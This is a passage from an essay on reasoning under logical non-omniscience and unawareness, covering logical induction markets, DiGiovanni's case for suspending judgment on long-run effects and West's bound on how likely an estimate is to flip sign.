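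In the Mercury case, the two failures involved different theories. Astronomers had not thought of relativity, and they had Newton's theory long before anyone worked out what it implied for the planet. Standard Bayesian theory assumes *logical omniscience*, so it can't account for implications that nobody has worked out. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, whether or not anybody has noticed the implication. Every provable statement must have a probability of 1, so being 90 per cent sure of a theorem one can't yet prove violates the theory.

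*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computable reasoner without this kind of omniscience. It works like a betting market in mathematical statements. A ticket for a statement pays £1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's current probability. Each day a theorem-proving program adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices. Each trader is a polynomial-time program that decides what to buy and sell.

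A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. Which outcomes count as possible depends on the statements the theorem-prover has settled so far. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a fast program writes out an endless series of theorems whose proofs are very long. Under this criterion, their prices must approach £1 as fast as the program writes the theorems, long before anyone has proved them. If the prices stayed below 90p, a trader could keep buying tickets and gain at least 10p on each when its proof arrived, which the criterion excludes. Similarly, the price of a statement that a certain digit of π is 7 must approach 10p for digits too remote to calculate in time, unless some fast trader can find a pattern in the digits. If the price stayed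 at 20p and a tenth of such statements were true, a trader could sell tickets and gain 10p on average. Over time, the price of each statement also settles on a limit, and the limits obey the axioms of probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n, it considers the first n traders in a list of all traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm finds them by trying one combination after another, which makes it far too slow to use.

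The guarantees also include no time limit. As with the estimates of M, no program can calculate how long each price takes to settle, because such a program could separate the statements provable in arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

Putnam's construction also defeats this reasoner, but calculating the contrary sequence takes longer than any trader is allowed, so no trader can profit from the pattern. The criterion therefore doesn't require the reasoner to learn it.

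Logical induction improves on the assumption of logical omniscience, and it also helps a little with unawareness. The reasoner starts with a few trading strategies and adds others over time from a list fixed in advance, so nobody has to invent them. A pattern that only the millionth trader can detect therefore need not affect prices for the first million days. A person trying to think of the next theory of gravity has no such list, or at least none that would reach a good theory within a lifetime.

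### Can anyone rank actions by all their consequences?

The outcome of a recent dispute depends on which of the two failures unawareness resembles. The dispute began in *effective altruism*, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good. Some of them judge an action by its effects on everyone who will ever live, and nobody has thought of most of those effects.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that impartial altruists have no basis for ranking their options. The usual method is to give each possible outcome a value and a probability, then compare the average value of each action. DiGiovanni thinks we understand distant outcomes too coarsely to do this. A phrase such as "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures of very different value, so any precise figure for it would be arbitrary. He therefore represents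 an action's worth by a set of averages, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if its average is higher for every way of filling them in.

DiGiovanni's worked example is research on keeping AI systems under control. This research might reduce the chance that AI systems take power from humans and settle the future according to their own values, but it might also increase that chance, for instance by making companies complacent. He puts the change in probability anywhere from −0.02 to +0.01. If avoiding that outcome were worth 100 units and nothing else mattered, the value of the research would range from a gain of 2 to a loss of 1, so it would be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. He says he made the numbers up, but argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

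DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out, because people don't discover considerations by fair sampling. They tend to notice those that interest them, that make action look worthwhile, or that their friends discuss. Even if we don't know the direction of the resulting bias, we can't assume there is none. Discovering one unexpected harm should also change what we expect of the effects still undiscovered, but it is unclear by how much.

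DiGiovanni's later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), responds to the worry that his argument would make every decision impossible, since we are unaware of many things even when we choose a restaurant. He replies that everyday comparisons usually come out the same under any reasonable way of filling in the gaps, while comparisons across the whole future don't. He adds that we still have other reasons for action, such as honesty and compassion.

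The weakest point in this argument is probably the demand for unanimity. If an action is better on ninety-nine reasonable ways of filling in the details and slightly worse on one, the rule leaves the comparison undecided, just as it would if they had split evenly. DiGiovanni requires unanimity because he thinks any weighting of the cases would be as arbitrary as the precise figures he set out to avoid. But deciding which cases are reasonable enough to include also takes judgment, and under this rule including a single case can change the result.

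West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, rejects the diagnosis. Suppose you know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that chickens provide less food than cattle per day on a factory farm. If someone then points out that a campaign against beef might increase the total number of days animals spend on these farms, they have given you the result of a calculation you had not done, rather than a new fact. West thinks that unawareness in general is unfinished calculation, and that we can estimate how much is left.

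Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another. Further thought will change it many times. West assumes that a rational person can't predict the direction of these changes, because anyone who expected to lower their estimate later should lower it now. (He compares this to the way logical inductors resist traders who anticipate their future prices.) Let R be the expected total of the squared changes still to come. Then R is also the variance of the final estimate, and a standard result, Cantelli's inequality, limits the chance that the final estimate has the opposite sign:

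P(flip) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v²/R)

Suppose the estimate is 6 and two considerations remain. One will move it up or down by 3 and the other by 4, with each direction equally likely. R is 9 + 16 = 25, so the limit on the chance of a flip is 1/(1 + 36/25), or 41 per cent. The four possible final estimates are 13, 7, 5 and −1, and only the last is negative, so the true chance is 25 per cent. With the same R, the limit would be 10 per cent for an estimate of 15 and 1 per cent for an estimate of 50.

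The inequality is sound, so the argument depends on whether R can be estimated. West's main assumption is that people think of the largest considerations first, as judged by what they already believe. Someone choosing between two research projects starts with how soon each would finish and how useful the results would be. They ask which project a friend called Bob would find cooler only much later. Bob may turn out to be an influential politician one day, but they have no reason to consider his opinion first.

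If considerations arrive in roughly this order, the past changes indicate the size of the future ones. Suppose each change is half as large as the one before. After changes of 8, 4 and 2, the sum of the squares of the remaining changes, R, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.3. With an estimate of 5, the chance of a flip is at most 5 per cent. But if the next consideration lowers the estimate by 8 instead of moving it by 1, the estimate becomes −3. If the halving resumes from there, R is about 21 and the limit rises to 70 per cent. West accepts that R can grow in this way, and that someone whose estimates keep swinging may never get a useful limit.

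West cites chess programs as evidence that the method works. Stockfish, the leading one, thinks for longer when its choice of best move has changed recently and stops when the choice has been stable. A commenter objected that chess programs can rely on such rules because people tuned them on a vast number of games, whereas the future of the world may not resemble any past cases. West replied that his inequality holds for any distribution, but conceded that the estimate of R depends on the distribution and deserves some scepticism. When another commenter asked what would happen if the player could not see the opponent's pieces, West answered that the inequality would still hold. This is true, but it does not make the estimate of R any more reliable.

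West's account is persuasive for missed implications but less convincing for missing hypotheses. By the 1880s, astronomers' figure for the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion had settled, and further calculation with Newton's laws would have changed it little. Someone judging by the size of recent changes would have expected few surprises, but the largest change, a new theory of gravity, was still more than thirty years away.

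West could answer that finding relativity was also a calculation, since anyone can list programs in order and one for relativity is on the list. He would be right in that sense, and for the ideal reasoner unawareness and unfinished calculation would be the same thing. But then no method of estimating the remainder R from the changes so far could be reliable for every such calculation, because the approximations to M can stop changing for longer than any computable waiting time and then change again. West's limit is best read as describing how stable a person expects their own opinion to be, and he says himself that the opinion may be quite wrong.

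None of this establishes DiGiovanni's conclusion, because R can be hard to estimate without leaving every comparison undecided. People could also reasonably disagree about how large R is. The case for suspending judgment is strongest where past estimates have repeatedly changed sign, and both writers treat such a record as a warning.

### When getting closer helps

Both sides compare real people with idealized versions of themselves who have finished thinking. DiGiovanni asks whether we have any reason to expect that our idealized selves would prefer one action, and West tries to estimate their verdict. Critics of *ideal epistemology*, the study of how a perfect reasoner would form beliefs, doubt that people who can't become perfect reasoners can learn anything from studying one. The philosopher Jennifer Carr answers in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) that ideal and non-ideal theories evaluate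 beliefs for different purposes. A standard that no human can meet would be poor advice, but it may still describe perfect rationality correctly.

For the ideal to serve as advice, getting closer to it must also improve a person's beliefs. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that it often does, at least for the requirement that probabilities be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.6 as well. If we score beliefs by their squared distance from the truth, this person's error is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both numbers to 0.5 cuts the error to 0.5, and even a partial correction to 0.55 cuts it to 0.505, again in either case.

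The direction of the change matters, however. Changing the numbers to 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain also brings their sum closer to 1, but the error rises to 1.45 if the day is dry. Other partial improvements can also do harm. The forecaster with two wrong coins would have done better to ignore the evidence than to follow Bayes' rule, although the ideal reasoner follows it. Economists call this the problem of the *second best*. When one condition for a perfect result cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make the result worse.

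Adding hypotheses is a safer way to approach the ideal. Under the forward-looking method, giving a new hypothesis a modest share of the probability can worsen the total log score by only a fraction of a bit over the whole future, while the possible improvement has no upper limit. This holds whether or not the true hypothesis is on the list. However, it covers only forecasts, not the time spent thinking of the new hypothesis and working out its predictions, which for a person is often the main drawback.

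Sometimes an experiment can replace the search. The food inspector could dip a fresh strip in clean water. If it turned positive, she would know something was wrong with the strips or with the way she used them, whether the cause was contamination, heat, a bad batch or something she had never thought of. She would not need to list those causes or divide probability among them before deciding to throw the strips away.
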